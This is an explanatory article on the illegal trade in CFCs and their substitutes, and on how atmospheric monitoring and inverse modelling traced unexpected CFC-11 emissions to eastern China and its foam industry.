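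Higher prices, though, gave the remaining smugglers more reason to continue. The Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Authorities Try to Put Freon Black Market on Ice* reported that customs officials saw the trade move from Miami to the Mexican border, and that the head of the Customs Service compared this to the pattern in drug smuggling. By January 1997 officials had seized 1.5 million pounds in total, but they thought 20 million had crossed the border in the previous year alone. A Miami customs agent later said the task force had taught smugglers "to try it someplace else". By 2001, however, Clark and Newman saw encouraging signs that smuggling into both the United States and Europe had declined. They campaign for enforcement and are inclined to credit it, but the decline they reported also weakened their own case for alarm.

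In Europe, the decisive change was probably a ban on selling and using CFCs, which took effect around 2000 with a few exceptions. The ban covered recycled CFCs too, so false recycling certificates no longer helped smugglers. They could still use false labels, and Danish refrigeration companies kept finding CFC-12 in cylinders marked HCFC-22.

International licensing arrived too late to explain these early declines. In September 1997 the parties agreed to an amendment requiring every member to license imports and exports of new, used and recycled ozone-depleting substances by January 2000, but only 63 countries had ratified it by October 2001. Licences gave customs officers a clear legal basis for seizing unlicensed shipments, but their effectiveness depended on the officials who administered them. Nepal introduced licensing in 2001 with a ceiling of 26 tonnes for the year, but its traders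 soon obtained bank letters of credit for 368 tonnes.

Smuggling had begun to move to developing countries, whose CFC consumption the Protocol froze in July 1999. Nepal became a route into India because India protected its own CFC producers with a 54 per cent import tax, while Nepal charged 5 per cent. Traders shipped CFCs through Indian ports to Nepal under customs seal, then sent them back over the border in small lots, often by handcart. About 880 tonnes entered India illegally between early 1999 and the first half of 2000. Much of the gas came from European factories, which were still allowed to make CFCs for the "basic domestic needs" of developing countries.

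Nepal declared imports of 420 tonnes but used only about 50 tonnes a year, a discrepancy that anyone comparing the two figures could have noticed. Britain's imports from Russia had stood out in the same way. But governments rarely made such comparisons routinely. Brack, Saunders and colleagues (2006), in *ODS Tracking*, studied ways to monitor the trade for the parties, who supported much of the resulting advice in principle but, according to the Environmental Investigation Agency, carried out little of it. A voluntary scheme that began in 2006, in which officials ask each other about a shipment before licensing it, has done better. Consultations reported for a 2019 award prevented more than 2,000 tonnes of illegal trade among 11 countries. Comparing records helped expose particular frauds, but nobody did it widely enough in the 1990s for it to have ended the black market.

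As long as factories kept producing CFCs, smugglers could find new routes and suppliers. China had replaced Russia as the main source of illegal CFCs by about 1997, before the Russian factories closed at the end of 2000 with money from foreign donors. In 2006 the United Nations Environment Programme estimated that up to 14,000 tonnes a year were still being smuggled into developing countries, well above the 9,000 that federal officials had estimated for the United States in 1994 and 1996. Licensing did not stop the Ningbo exporter. In 2005 its sales manager told undercover investigators that the company had used up its export licence but could ship CFC-12 in packaging for HFC-134a.

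The Multilateral Fund was by then paying China to close its CFC plants, and China ended production for ordinary uses in 2007. Other developing countries had to follow by 2010. Ozone Action had argued in 1995 that ending all production would make smuggled CFCs easy to identify, because any CFCs found would be illegal. American manufacturers replied that if they stopped exporting, India and China would build more factories and might not shut them on time. Both arguments had some merit, but China's growing output shows that Western exports did not prevent new capacity.

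Demand for CFCs was also shrinking. If a tenth of the remaining cars had been scrapped each year, the 80 million American cars that needed CFC refills would have fallen to about 34 million after eight years. This decline explains why the trade never recovered in rich countries even while cheap CFCs were still on sale elsewhere, but it was too slow to explain why smuggling into Miami fell within a few years of the first arrests.

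The timing therefore suggests that smuggling first declined because of policing in the United States and the ban on sales in Europe, and that the worldwide trade later faded because of plant closures and ageing equipment. Licensing and trade records made enforcement easier but did not end smuggling while supply was plentiful. The effect of each change can't be measured precisely, because the quantities were only estimates and several changes happened at once. The CFC-11 discovery later showed that closing the known plants had not ruled out secret ones.

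### From CFCs to their substitutes

The conditions that had made CFC smuggling profitable returned when rich countries began to restrict HCFCs first and developing countries went on producing them. American investigators responded with Operation Catch-22, comparing importers' customs declarations with the allowances EPA had issued. According to the Environmental Investigation Agency's *Miami vice*, this helped them spot suspicious shipments early. They caught the Kroy Corporation of Miami, which had illegally imported 418 tonnes of HCFC-22. Its director received 30 months in prison, and the director of a company that had knowingly bought some of the gas received 13 months.

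HFC smuggling followed after the European Union introduced quotas for the gases in 2015. By 2018, the permitted supply had fallen by more than a third and prices had reached six to 13 times their 2015 level. The Environmental Investigation Agency estimates that illegal HFCs amounted to 20 to 30 per cent of the legal trade in 2021. The European quotas count each gas by its warming effect, so a tonne of a strongly warming blend such as R-404A uses far more quota, and smugglers have most to gain from bringing in those gases. An industry representative estimated in 2020 that one shipment could earn €200,000, while the fine might be only €5,000. European lawmakers tightened the rules in 2024.

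US prosecutors charged a San Diego man in their first case under a 2020 law that limits HFCs. They alleged that he had driven the gas across the Mexican border under a tarpaulin and tools and sold it through online marketplaces, Scientific American reported. Another driver was sentenced on 10 February 2026 after officers in Brownsville, Texas, found 17 containers of HFCs in the vehicle, according to Refindustry (2026). In the 1990s, border police based in Brownsville caught a father and son wading across the Rio Grande, each with two cases of CFC-12 under his arms.

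## How was secret CFC-11 production found in the air?

Investigators in the 1990s traced smuggled CFCs through cargoes, invoices and tax returns. Those methods work best when the gas crosses a border. If a factory secretly makes CFC-11 and sells it to foam makers in the same country, customs officers have nothing to inspect. But the gas itself is harder to hide, because some of it escapes while workers make it or blow the foam. It lasts in the air for about half a century on average, long enough for winds to spread it around the world.

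Nature makes no measurable amount of CFC-11. In air trapped in packed polar snow from before factories made CFCs in bulk, scientists found levels of CFC-11 that they could not distinguish from zero. *Report on the Unexpected Emissions of CFC-11* (Chipperfield, Hegglin and colleagues, 2021), a review for the Montreal Protocol's scientific panel, concludes that volcanoes and other natural sources cannot be affecting today's levels. Any CFC-11 in the air therefore came from a factory, but it is hard to tell whether the factory made it recently or decades ago.

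### Two monitoring networks

James Lovelock made the first measurements of CFC-11 in the air at Adrigole, on the Irish coast, in the summers of 1970 and 1971. Two long-running networks grew out of this kind of work. The US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) runs one of them. It began analysing air samples in 1977 from Alaska, Colorado, Hawaii, American Samoa and the South Pole, and by 2018 it was using 12 remote sites. About once a week, when the wind blows from a clean direction, staff at each site fill a pair of flasks and send them to a laboratory in Boulder, Colorado. There a gas chromatograph separates the gases by passing the air through a long, thin tube, which they leave at different times, and a detector measures the amount of CFC-11. Six of the sites also have automatic instruments that take several readings a day.

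The other network, the Advanced Global Atmospheric Gases Experiment (AGAGE), started in 1978. It has several affiliated stations and nine main ones, where identical instruments sample the air about every two hours. The two networks regularly compare their measurements, and their results for CFC-11 differ by about 1 part per trillion (ppt), or half a per cent.

Weekly flask samples from remote places are good for measuring the global average, because the air there has had time to mix, but poor for locating a source. Scientists need frequent readings to do that, taken close enough to industrial regions to catch plumes of pollution before they disperse.

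The instruments have to be very precise. Releasing 100,000 tonnes (100 gigagrams) of CFC-11 would raise its average level worldwide by about 4.3 ppt, according to Chipperfield and colleagues. An extra 13,000 tonnes a year, roughly the amount in question, would therefore add less than 0.6 ppt a year to a background of more than 230 ppt. After NOAA upgraded a detector in 2009, the two flasks in a pair typically agreed to within 0.25 ppt. Averaging over all the sites reduced the uncertainty in the yearly global figure to between 0.1 and 0.2 ppt.

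### What changed after 2012

The amount of CFC-11 in the air peaked at about 265 ppt around 1994 and then fell. The decline should have sped up after 2002, as reported production shrank towards zero and the bank of CFC-11 in old foam slowly emptied. Instead, it stayed at about 2.1 ppt a year for a decade and then slowed. *An unexpected and persistent increase in global emissions of ozone-depleting CFC-11* (Montzka, Dutton and colleagues, 2018) reported that the level was falling by only 1.0 ppt a year between mid-2015 and mid-2017. NOAA's factsheet *An unexpected and persistent increases in global emissions of ozone-depleting CFC-11* (2018) gives the expected rate for 2015 to 2017 as 2.5 ppt a year.

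CFC-11 levels kept falling despite the illegal production, but too slowly. This slow decline was the evidence of that production, and it was easy to miss and open to other explanations. Stephen Montzka, who led the NOAA work, called it "the most surprising and unexpected thing that I've observed in 27 years" of measurements, in Colorado Public Radio's *NOAA Boulder Research Banned Ozone Depleting Chemical on the Rise* (2018).

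A faulty instrument was unlikely to have caused the apparent slowdown in CFC-11's decline. NOAA's flask and on-site instruments used different detectors, and all recorded the slowdown, as did AGAGE's separate stations. Montzka (2020) pointed out in a lecture that it appeared at every site, first in the Northern Hemisphere and later in the Southern. Satellite measurements of CFC-11 several kilometres up also showed a slower decline after 2012, as did measurements of the whole column of air above a Swiss mountain observatory.

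The second sign was a wider gap between CFC-11 concentrations in the northern and southern hemispheres. Most industry is in the north, and northern and southern air take about a year to mix, so the north always has slightly more of a gas that people are still releasing. The gap narrowed as CFC-11 emissions fell in earlier decades, but after 2012 it widened from roughly 2 parts per trillion to roughly 3. The gap had last been that wide, and the global decline that slow, in the late 1990s, when factories were still legally making tens of thousands of tonnes of CFC-11 a year.

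Slower mixing between the hemispheres could also have widened the gap. Montzka and his colleagues calculated that the exchange time would have had to lengthen from 1.1 years to 1.7 to explain it. Slower mixing would also have increased the north–south differences of two other industrial gases, HCFC-22 and HFC-134a, so they checked those. The measurements were consistent with a change of less than 10 per cent in the exchange time, far too little to explain the CFC-11 gap.

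The third sign came from Mauna Loa, a volcano in Hawaii where NOAA has an observatory 3,400 metres above the sea. In autumn, some of the air that arrives there has recently passed over eastern Asia and contains extra HCFC-22, the common refrigerant, and dichloromethane, an industrial solvent. These two gases rose and fell together in the samples every autumn from 2009 onwards. CFC-11 began to rise and fall with them only in 2013. From then on, a sample with unusually high HCFC-22 was likely to have unusually high CFC-11 as well.

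Polluted Asian air was already reaching Hawaii in 2009, so the new pattern meant that its contents had changed. For the 2018 paper, the team used a computer model of the winds to check where the air had been. Samples with high HCFC-22 had been more exposed to eastern Asia than samples with low HCFC-22 in both 2011 and 2016, but their CFC-11 was high only in 2016. Air from Japan had influenced both high- and low-CFC-11 samples, so Japan was a less likely source. For a later study, *A decline in global CFC-11 emissions during 2018−2019*, Montzka, Dutton and colleagues (2021) ran the same model backwards, tracing 100,000 imaginary parcels of air from the observatory's altitude through up to 30 days of recorded weather.

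The correlation also gave a very rough estimate of the amount. If CFC-11 rises by 0.15 ppt for every 1 ppt of HCFC-22, and China emits about 150 Gg of HCFC-22 a year, then its CFC-11 emissions should be about 0.15 × 150 Gg × 1.6, or 36 Gg a year. The factor of 1.6 is there because a CFC-11 molecule is 1.6 times as heavy as an HCFC-22 molecule. The 0.15 is illustrative, but the team's own calculation gave 30 to 40 Gg a year. This method assumes that both gases come from the same places in constant proportions, which may not be true. The team stressed that it could not reliably identify the source of the extra CFC-11, and later work nearer to China gave a much smaller figure for the east of the country.

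### Calculating emissions from the air

To turn a slower decline into a quantity of gas, scientists use a mass balance:

Emissions = yearly change in the amount in the air + amount destroyed in the year

The amount destroyed depends on the atmospheric lifetime:

Amount destroyed = amount in the air ÷ lifetime

The level of CFC-11 was falling, so the change is negative. Without new emissions, the air would have lost the full amount that sunlight destroyed. It lost less than that, and the difference is the amount emitted.

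Before the slowdown, the average CFC-11 level was about 249 ppt, or 5,727 Gg at 23 Gg per ppt. With a lifetime of 57.5 years, sunlight destroys 99.6 Gg of that in a year. The level was falling by only 2.1 ppt a year, or 48.3 Gg, so people must have been releasing 51.3 Gg a year to make up the difference. The later column uses a level of 232 ppt, falling by 1.0 ppt a year.

| Gg a year, except where stated | 2002–2012 | After the slowdown | Difference |
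|---|---|---|---|
| Amount in the air (Gg) | 5,727 | 5,336 | −391 |
| Change in that amount | −48.3 | −23.0 | +25.3 |
| Destroyed, 57.5-year lifetime | 99.6 | 92.8 | −6.8 |
| **Emissions, 57.5-year lifetime** | **51.3** | **69.8** | **+18.5** |
| Published estimate | 54 | 67 | +13 |
| Destroyed, 52-year lifetime | 110.1 | 102.6 | −7.5 |
| **Emissions, 52-year lifetime** | **61.8** | **79.6** | **+17.8** |

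The simple calculation comes within 3 Gg of both published figures but overstates the rise between them, partly because the periods differ. The rate of 1.0 ppt a year applies to mid-2015 to mid-2017, when the decline was especially slow, whereas the published figure of 67 Gg is an average for 2014 to 2016. Using 1.1 ppt a year for the later decline gives emissions of 67.5 Gg. A difference of 0.1 ppt a year in the rate of decline therefore changes the estimate by more than 2,000 tonnes a year, so the measurements need careful calibration.

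Montzka and his colleagues used a slightly more detailed version of the same calculation. They divided the atmosphere into three boxes, one for the lower atmosphere of each hemisphere and one for the stratosphere, where nearly all CFC-11 breaks down. Air moved between the boxes at fixed rates, and they calculated the emissions needed to reproduce the measured levels. The model gave a rise in annual emissions of 13 ± 5 Gg, or about 25 per cent. A more detailed model with 12 boxes gave similar results.

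The lifetime of CFC-11 in the atmosphere is the least certain number in the calculation. The best estimate when the paper appeared was 52 years, with a likely range of 43 to 67. The team used 57.5 to match its three-dimensional models of the atmosphere. A shorter lifetime means sunlight destroys more CFC-11 each year, so people must be releasing more to produce the same measured decline. Using 52 years instead of 57.5 adds about 10 Gg to emissions in both periods but alters the rise between them by less than 1 Gg. Because the starting level is higher, the percentage rise falls from the published 25 per cent to 21.

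So scientists could be fairly confident that emissions had risen without being sure of their total size. This uncertainty matters more when they compare emissions with the leakage expected from the bank, because that comparison depends on the total.

### Winds, old foam and accidents

New production was only one possible explanation for the slowdown. The decline at ground level would also slow, without any new emissions, if less CFC-11 reached the part of the stratosphere where sunlight destroys it, or if air depleted of CFC-11 returned to the surface more slowly. The circulation of the stratosphere varies from year to year, and a strong El Niño, a periodic warming of the tropical Pacific that shifts weather patterns, occurred in late 2015 and early 2016.

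Montzka and his colleagues used two three-dimensional models, driven by recorded weather, to test whether changes in atmospheric circulation could explain the slowdown in CFC-11's decline. When they held emissions constant after 2012, the simulated CFC-11 fell faster than the real CFC-11, so circulation alone could not explain the slowdown. When they used the full rise in emissions estimated with the three-box model, the simulated CFC-11 fell too slowly. They concluded that circulation might account for as much as half of the apparent rise in emissions.

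The gap between the hemispheres was stronger evidence against a purely natural cause, because it did not widen in any simulation with constant emissions. A change in circulation should also have affected other long-lived gases, including CFC-12 and CFC-113, but they showed no change as large or lasting as CFC-11's.

Later work lowered the estimate of circulation's role. The 2021 study by Montzka and his colleagues combined both networks' data and used two three-dimensional models to estimate how much the winds had distorted each year's result. Average annual emissions rose by 13 Gg between 2008–2012 and 2014–2018, from 56 to 69 Gg, compared with about 14 Gg before the correction. Chipperfield and colleagues treat this result as replacing the earlier suggestion that circulation might explain up to half of the rise. The uncertainty is still large, at 7 Gg either way, so the total would be less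 convincing without the separate evidence from the hemispheres and Mauna Loa.

Old foam was a more obvious possible source. The bank of CFC-11 in it was so large that a small increase in the leak rate could release thousands of extra tonnes. Montzka and his colleagues started from an estimate that the bank held 1,420 Gg in 2008. The table uses that figure for the start of the year. To get each later year's figure, we subtract the previous year's emissions and add the small amount of production that governments reported. For earlier years, we reverse the calculation.

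| Year | Bank at start of year (Gg) | Emissions (Gg) | Share of bank released |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2006 | 1,509 | 50.8 | 3.4% |
| 2012 | 1,206 | 50.9 | 4.2% |
| 2016 | 963 | 68.0 | 7.1% |

If no one was making new CFC-11, the world's old foam and equipment must have been leaking twice as fast in 2016 as ten years earlier. NOAA's factsheet describes such an increase, from 3.5 to 7 per cent, as very unlikely. Demolishing a building can make its foam release CFC-11 faster, but demolition rates change gradually. A surge in demolition should also have begun in the rich countries that used most of the CFC-11 in the 1970s, but emissions from the United States fell between 2008 and 2014.

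The size of the bank is uncertain. An analysis that Chipperfield and colleagues cite put it at between 900 and 2,300 Gg in 2018, not counting any illegal production. A bank near the top of that range could have supplied all the emissions at a leak rate of about 3 per cent. But it would still have had to start leaking much faster, because estimated global emissions rose by 35 per cent, from 50.9 Gg in 2012 to 68.9 Gg in 2014, while any bank without new supplies would have been shrinking. The argument against old foam as the source therefore depends more on how suddenly emissions rose than on the exact size of the bank.

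Somebody might instead have used old CFC-11 from storage tanks. NOAA considers this unlikely because it thinks little of the bank was in readily usable stockpiles. Extra emissions of 13,000 tonnes a year for three years would have required 39,000 tonnes, and a trader who had kept that much since before 2010 would have had to store it for years with no prospect of selling it legally.

Factories can also produce some CFC-11 by accident when they add fluorine to chlorinated methanes to make HCFC-22. Montzka and his colleagues expected the quantities to be fairly small and thought that factories would capture most of the gas and recycle or destroy it. They gave no measurements to support this, so their case against accidental production was weaker than their case against circulation or old foam. But China was already making large amounts of HCFC-22 before 2013, so accidental production would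 not readily explain why CFC-11 emissions increased so abruptly.

Montzka and his colleagues concluded by elimination that the most likely explanation was new, unreported production. They inferred this from atmospheric measurements and had not found a factory. The most they could say about its location was that emissions from eastern Asia had increased.

### Following the plumes

Readings from most stations were no help in locating the source. Regional signals in Europe, North America and Australia were consistent with falling emissions, Matthew Rigby of the University of Bristol explained in Science News' *Emissions of a banned ozone-destroying chemical have been traced to China*. The exceptions were Gosan, on the South Korean island of Jeju, and Hateruma, a small Japanese island east of Taiwan. Both stations take frequent readings and are downwind of industrial regions for part of the year.

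CFC-11 measurements at Gosan show a smooth baseline, the level in well-mixed air from far away, with spikes above it from plumes of pollution. The spikes stayed about the same size from 2008 to 2012, then grew, and some rose 50 to 70 parts per trillion above the baseline. They were much easier to see than the global signal of half a part per trillion a year.

The size of a spike in CFC-11 readings depends on the distance to the source and the wind, as well as on how many tonnes were emitted. A small factory just upwind can produce the same reading as a large one farther away, and a light wind lets more gas collect in the air than a strong one. Rigby, Park and colleagues (2019), in *Increase in CFC-11 emissions from eastern China based on atmospheric observations*, used inverse modelling to separate these effects. This method works backwards from measurements to the emissions that would best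 explain them.

The researchers began with a transport model like the one for Mauna Loa. For each measurement, the model uses weather records to calculate where the air had been and how much a given release from each place would have affected the measurement. The resulting map is called a footprint. The footprint shifts with the wind, which allows researchers to tell one source from another.

A simplified example with invented figures shows how. Suppose only regions A and B emit CFC-11. On Monday the wind blows mainly from A, so each Gg a year emitted there adds 2 ppt at the station, while each Gg from B adds only 0.5 ppt. The spike measures 22 ppt. By Thursday the wind has turned, the two regions have swapped influence, and the spike measures 13 ppt:

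Monday: 2A + 0.5B = 22
Thursday: 0.5A + 2B = 13

The only solution is 10 Gg a year from A and 4 Gg from B. If the wind had blown from A on both days, the second reading would have added almost no information, and many combinations of emissions from A and B would have fitted the data.

In practice the calculation includes thousands of readings and many small areas, the weather records are imperfect, and the wind seldom crosses some places on its way to the station. No set of emissions fits every reading exactly, and many different sets fit about equally well. Researchers therefore usually start with a first guess, based for example on where industry is concentrated, and let the measurements correct it. In a common form of the method, the computer looks for the emissions with the lowest total score:

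Score = sum of [(measured − predicted) ÷ uncertainty]² + sum of [(emissions − first guess) ÷ uncertainty]²

The first part penalises emissions that would produce the wrong spikes. The second penalises large departures from the first guess, which prevents the computer from assigning implausible emissions to a place whose emissions the station hardly detects. The uncertainties set the weight of each part. If researchers are too confident in their first guess, even good measurements will barely change the result. If they are not confident enough, errors in the wind data may show up as emissions.

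Instrument errors are tiny compared with errors in the transport models, which are hard to quantify. Rigby and colleagues therefore had four research groups make the calculation independently, using four inversion methods and two transport models driven by different weather data. The stations could detect emissions well only from the Korean Peninsula, western Japan and a part of eastern China with about 35 per cent of the country's population. This part included Beijing, Shanghai and the provinces between and around them.

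All four groups found that emissions from eastern China had increased. On average, emissions rose from 6.4 Gg a year in 2008–2012 to 13.4 Gg a year in 2014–2017, an increase of 7 ± 3 Gg a year. The increase came mainly from around Shandong and Hebei provinces, and the groups found no significant increase from Korea or western Japan.

Agreement among the four groups makes it less likely that one faulty method produced the result, but they could still share an error because they relied on the same two stations. A separate study by Adcock and colleagues, which used air samples from Taiwan, helps address this. They compared CFC-11 with a gas whose emissions they considered better known, much as Montzka's team had done at Mauna Loa. According to Chipperfield and colleagues, Adcock's team also found an increase of 7 Gg a year, though with a larger uncertainty of 5 Gg and for slightly different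 years.

### How much of the rise came from eastern China?

Rigby and colleagues attributed "at least 40 to 60 per cent" of the global increase to eastern China. The regional increase was 7 Gg a year. For the same periods, the global increase was 17 Gg according to NOAA's measurements and 11 Gg according to AGAGE's:

7 ÷ 17 = 41%
7 ÷ 11 = 64%

The range therefore largely reflects the difference between the two networks. The estimate is worded "at least" because changes in circulation may have exaggerated the global rise, in which case eastern China's share of the true rise would be larger. But the range leaves out the uncertainty in the regional increase, which could have been anywhere from 4 to 10 Gg. Chipperfield and colleagues later gave the share as 60 per cent, plus or minus 40. Eastern China was clearly a major source, but it could have caused anywhere from a fifth to nearly all of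 the increase.

The rest could have come from other parts of China or from countries where no station was close enough to detect it. *How we traced 'mystery emissions' of CFCs back to eastern China*, a Dialogue Earth article by members of the research team, says they would not have solved the puzzle if the main sources had been a few hundred kilometres farther west or south.

The regional figures were further evidence against old foam as the source. A previous estimate, based on reported consumption and leak rates, had put China's entire CFC-11 bank at 54 Gg in 2013. Eastern China alone emitted about 56 Gg between 2014 and 2017. For the bank to supply that much, every refrigerator, building and storage tank in the country would have had to lose all its CFC-11 within four years, including those in provinces whose emissions the stations could not detect.

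The bank might have been larger than the estimated 54 Gg, since nobody had counted China's old foam piece by piece. Chipperfield and colleagues reply that to explain the emissions, even a substantially larger bank would have had to start leaking about ten times as fast within five years. A sudden wave of demolition could in principle have caused this, but they consider it highly unlikely. The global argument had depended on a bank whose size was uncertain by more than a factor of two, but the mismatch in eastern China was much harder to explain away.

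### Why the map did not lead to a factory

Even with frequent readings, inverse modelling can map emissions only at scales of tens to hundreds of kilometres. By the time a plume has crossed the Yellow Sea to Gosan, gas from neighbouring towns has mixed, and a small error in the recorded wind direction can shift the plume's apparent origin from one town to another. The station also detects nearby sources more strongly than distant ones, so the map becomes less reliable farther inland. Shandong and Hebei together cover about 340,000 square kilometres, roughly the area of Germany. An illegal workshop can fit in a single shed, which is too small for inverse modelling to locate.

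A more detailed map would still have shown where the CFC-11 escaped, not necessarily where it was made. A chemical plant could ship the gas to foam makers hundreds of kilometres away and leak little at its own site. The study could not determine which industries were responsible, according to the University of Bristol's *Scientists discover the source of new CFC emissions*. By then, journalists and campaigners on the ground had found evidence against foam makers.

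Other gases later provided a clue about production. Factories usually make CFC-11 from carbon tetrachloride, some of which escapes. Emissions of carbon tetrachloride from eastern China rose from about 6 Gg a year in 2011–2012 to about 11 Gg in 2014–2017 and then fell back. *A decline in emissions of CFC-11 and related chemicals from eastern China* (Park, Prinn and Rigby, 2021) interprets this kind of evidence as a sign that factories there had made CFC-11 as well as used it. Carbon tetrachloride has many other industrial sources, so the rise in emissions supports this conclusion but doesn't prove it.

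### Five years from onset to publication

CFC-11 emissions began to increase in 2013. Montzka and his colleagues submitted their paper on 7 November 2017, and *Nature* published it online on 16 May 2018, about five years after the increase began. Rigby and colleagues published the link to eastern China on 23 May 2019.

Most of the delay in the first five years came from having to distinguish a lasting rise from ordinary variation. Review and publication took only about six months. Estimated CFC-11 emissions rose from 50.9 Gg in 2012 to 58.7 Gg in 2013, but the 2013 estimate had an uncertainty of 5.3 Gg, so the difference could easily have been chance. The 2014 estimate of 68.9 Gg showed a much clearer rise, but the method needs measurements up to the middle of the following year, so nobody could have calculated that figure before mid-2015.

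Even then, scientists had only one year of high emissions estimates. Natural variations in the stratosphere, which follow a cycle of a little over two years, typically shift a single year's estimate by about 6 Gg and can shift it by as much as 10 Gg. Averaging over three to five years removes most of this effect. The El Niño of 2015–16 was another reason to wait. Scientists could not estimate emissions for 2016, the third high year in a row, until mid-2017. Montzka and his colleagues submitted their paper a few months later.

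Gosan's instruments had recorded larger CFC-11 spikes since 2013, but the researchers said in Dialogue Earth that they began looking for clues in other stations' measurements after the 2018 paper appeared.

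## Who was using the illegal CFC-11, and why did it pay?

In May 2018, Montzka and his colleagues could say only that CFC-11 emissions from eastern Asia had increased. Within six weeks, campaigners and journalists had found people in China who openly admitted using the gas to make insulating foam.

### What the foam makers said

The Environmental Investigation Agency (EIA) started with foam because it had been the main use of CFC-11, and China accounts for about 40 per cent of the world's polyurethane foam market. Its investigators searched business websites for companies that made rigid foam or sold the ingredients, and contacted 25 of them. Twenty-one replied and 18 said they used CFC-11, according to Caixin's *China Continues to Dispute Mounting CFC Pollution Evidence* (2019). The 18 companies were spread over ten provinces, and EIA's *Blowing It* (July 2018) concluded that using CFC-11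 was common practice across the industry. Avipsa Mahapatra, who led the work, told UPI that the companies were "quite blasé" about it.

Foam makers produce rigid foam by mixing two liquids, which the Chinese trade calls the black agent and the white agent, and the white agent contains the blowing agent. EIA reported that some traders said they made CFC-11 themselves, while others bought it from factories whose location they would not disclose. One trader pointed to hidden, unlicensed plants in Inner Mongolia, according to Cooling Post's *CFC11 in China a "massive crime"*.

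Reporters found the same practice in Xingfu, a town in Shandong with about 1,700 businesses that make cooking and refrigeration equipment. In June 2018, The New York Times' *In a High-Stakes Environmental Whodunit* quoted a refrigerator factory owner there, who said he and many other small manufacturers had used CFC-11 until recently. "Of course, we chose the cheaper foam agent," he said. During the interview, four officials walked in and ordered his factory to close.

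An admission like this is good evidence that the speaker used CFC-11, since it could lead to a fine, but much weaker evidence about anyone else. Traders hoping to make a sale and factory owners trying to excuse themselves both have reason to describe an illegal product as normal. EIA also found the companies through an online search, which favours firms that advertise, so the figure of 18 out of 21 can't be applied to the thousands of others.

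A company representative told EIA that the market contained ten times as much CFC-11 as HCFC-141b, the main legal blowing agent. That may have been true of the firms this person dealt with, but it was not true of China as a whole. China's production quota for HCFC-141b was just over 60,000 tonnes a year, so Chinese foam makers would have been using some 600,000 tonnes of CFC-11, about 50% more than the whole world made at its peak in the late 1980s.

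EIA later had a laboratory test foam from three of the companies. *Tip of the Iceberg*, EIA's November 2018 report, says every sample contained CFC-11. The tests confirmed that these companies had told the truth about their foam, but could not show how much CFC-11 the companies used or where it came from.

Some foam makers may not have known they were using CFC-11. Small foam makers usually buy white agent ready-mixed in drums, and if the supplier gives them the right mixing instructions, they may never learn which blowing agent it contains. The treaty's Technology and Economic Assessment Panel makes this point in its report on the unexpected emissions (TEAP, 2019). In such cases, the company that blended the white agent chose the blowing agent.

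### Cheap gas and small fines

Developing countries began phasing out HCFC-141b in 2013. Those in Asia and the Pacific reported to the Multilateral Fund that their consumption fell from 86,103 tonnes in 2012 to 67,303 in 2013 and 50,471 in 2015. Shao Changying, an environment official in Shandong, wrote that some foam manufacturers had gone back to buying CFC-11 illegally as HCFC-141b became much more expensive.

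The prices in TEAP's report show roughly what each choice cost. The last column applies them to an imaginary workshop that uses 20 tonnes of blowing agent a year. The calculation assumes that the workshop needs the same weight of each agent, which is only roughly true.

| Blowing agent | Price per kg | Yearly cost for the workshop |
|---|---|---|
| CFC-11 (one offer) | $2.20 | $44,000 |
| HCFC-141b, before duties | $1.50–3 | $30,000–60,000 |
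| HFCs | $8–11 | $160,000–220,000 |
| HFOs, newer fluorocarbons that warm the climate less | $11–17 | $220,000–340,000 |

The CFC-11 offer is almost exactly in the middle of the price range for HCFC-141b, so the illegal gas was not always cheaper. One seller told EIA that HCFC-141b cost about $150 a tonne more, in which case using CFC-11 would have saved the workshop only $3,000 a year. But if the workshop could no longer get HCFC-141b and had to buy HFCs instead, using CFC-11 would have saved it at least $116,000. The shortage of HCFC-141b therefore explains the temptation to use CFC-11 better than the ordinary price difference between the two does.

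Stephen Andersen told The New York Times that some other legal substitutes were cheaper than CFC-11, but the small manufacturers its reporters met seemed unaware of them or unwilling to pay for new equipment. Larger foam factories had mostly moved to hydrocarbons, often with money from the Multilateral Fund. Few small workshops could afford to switch, and the Fund excluded companies founded after September 2007. An industry insider told Dialogue Earth that foreign multinationals controlled the supply of the newest blowing agents. But switching from HCFC-141b to CFC-11 required hardly any change to the recipe or the machines.

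The penalties were small. Companies caught making, selling or using CFC-11 faced confiscation and a fine of between $750 and $150,000. If we ignore confiscation and closure, breaking the law pays when:

yearly saving > chance of being caught in a year × fine

A workshop saving $3,000 a year by using CFC-11 would still gain even if inspectors caught it every year and imposed the minimum fine. With the maximum fine, a 2 per cent chance of being caught would be enough to cancel the saving. For a workshop whose alternative was HFCs, that chance would have to be above 77 per cent, even with the maximum fine. A large fine could therefore have deterred workshops that used CFC-11 to save a little money, but not those that saw HFCs as their only other option.

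The chance of being caught seems to have been low. Several factory operators told EIA that inspectors rarely came. One said local officials called before an inspection and told him to shut the factory, and another kept a stock of the legal blowing agent "just for show". A third company put up a sign calling itself a "Farming Plant", according to PlasticsToday's *Surge in atmospheric CFC-11 levels points to illegal Chinese use*.

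CFC-11 producers had even less to fear from fines. A Shandong company made 1,102 tonnes of CFC-11 between November 2011 and October 2012. At $2,200 a tonne, that would have sold for about $2.4 million, so about three weeks' sales would have covered the maximum fine. Some producers also faced criminal charges, but Shao wrote that only a small number of suspects had received the punishment they deserved.

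The Shandong company was producing CFC-11 on a large scale before the phase-out of HCFC-141b began, so the shortage and price of HCFC-141b can't have created the black market. They may explain why the market grew from 2013 onwards, when emissions started to rise.

Changes in demand for foam are harder to interpret. China required better insulation in buildings, which increased the need for foam. But it also tightened its fire rules after a series of fatal fires, and TEAP says this greatly reduced the use of rigid polyurethane in buildings. Some manufacturers may have thought CFC-11 would make their foam safer. A quick search by TEAP's experts found 13 patents from 2017 that involved using CFC-11 in foam, and several of the recent patents they looked at were for fire-resistant materials. CFC-11 does not burn, but foam made with it still needs flame retardants.

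The legal supply is now shrinking further. According to ChemRadar's *China Starts Countdown to HCFC-141b Production Ban Begins* (2025), China's environment ministry announced a two-phase ban on using HCFC-141b as a blowing agent in November 2025, and making spray foam with it became illegal on 1 July 2026. Small workshops that still depend on HCFC-141b will face the same choice as before, but with no legal supply of it at any price.

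### Why production must far exceed emissions

Scientists had measured an increase in emissions of about 13,000 tonnes a year. The factories responsible must have been making several times as much, because most of the CFC-11 in rigid foam stays sealed in the bubbles. Some escapes at the chemical plant and some while workers make the foam. After that, finished foam usually leaks only 0.5 to 1.5 per cent a year. Leaving out this slow leak, the calculation is:

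Share emitted = share lost at the plant + (share remaining × share lost in foaming)
Production = emissions ÷ share emitted

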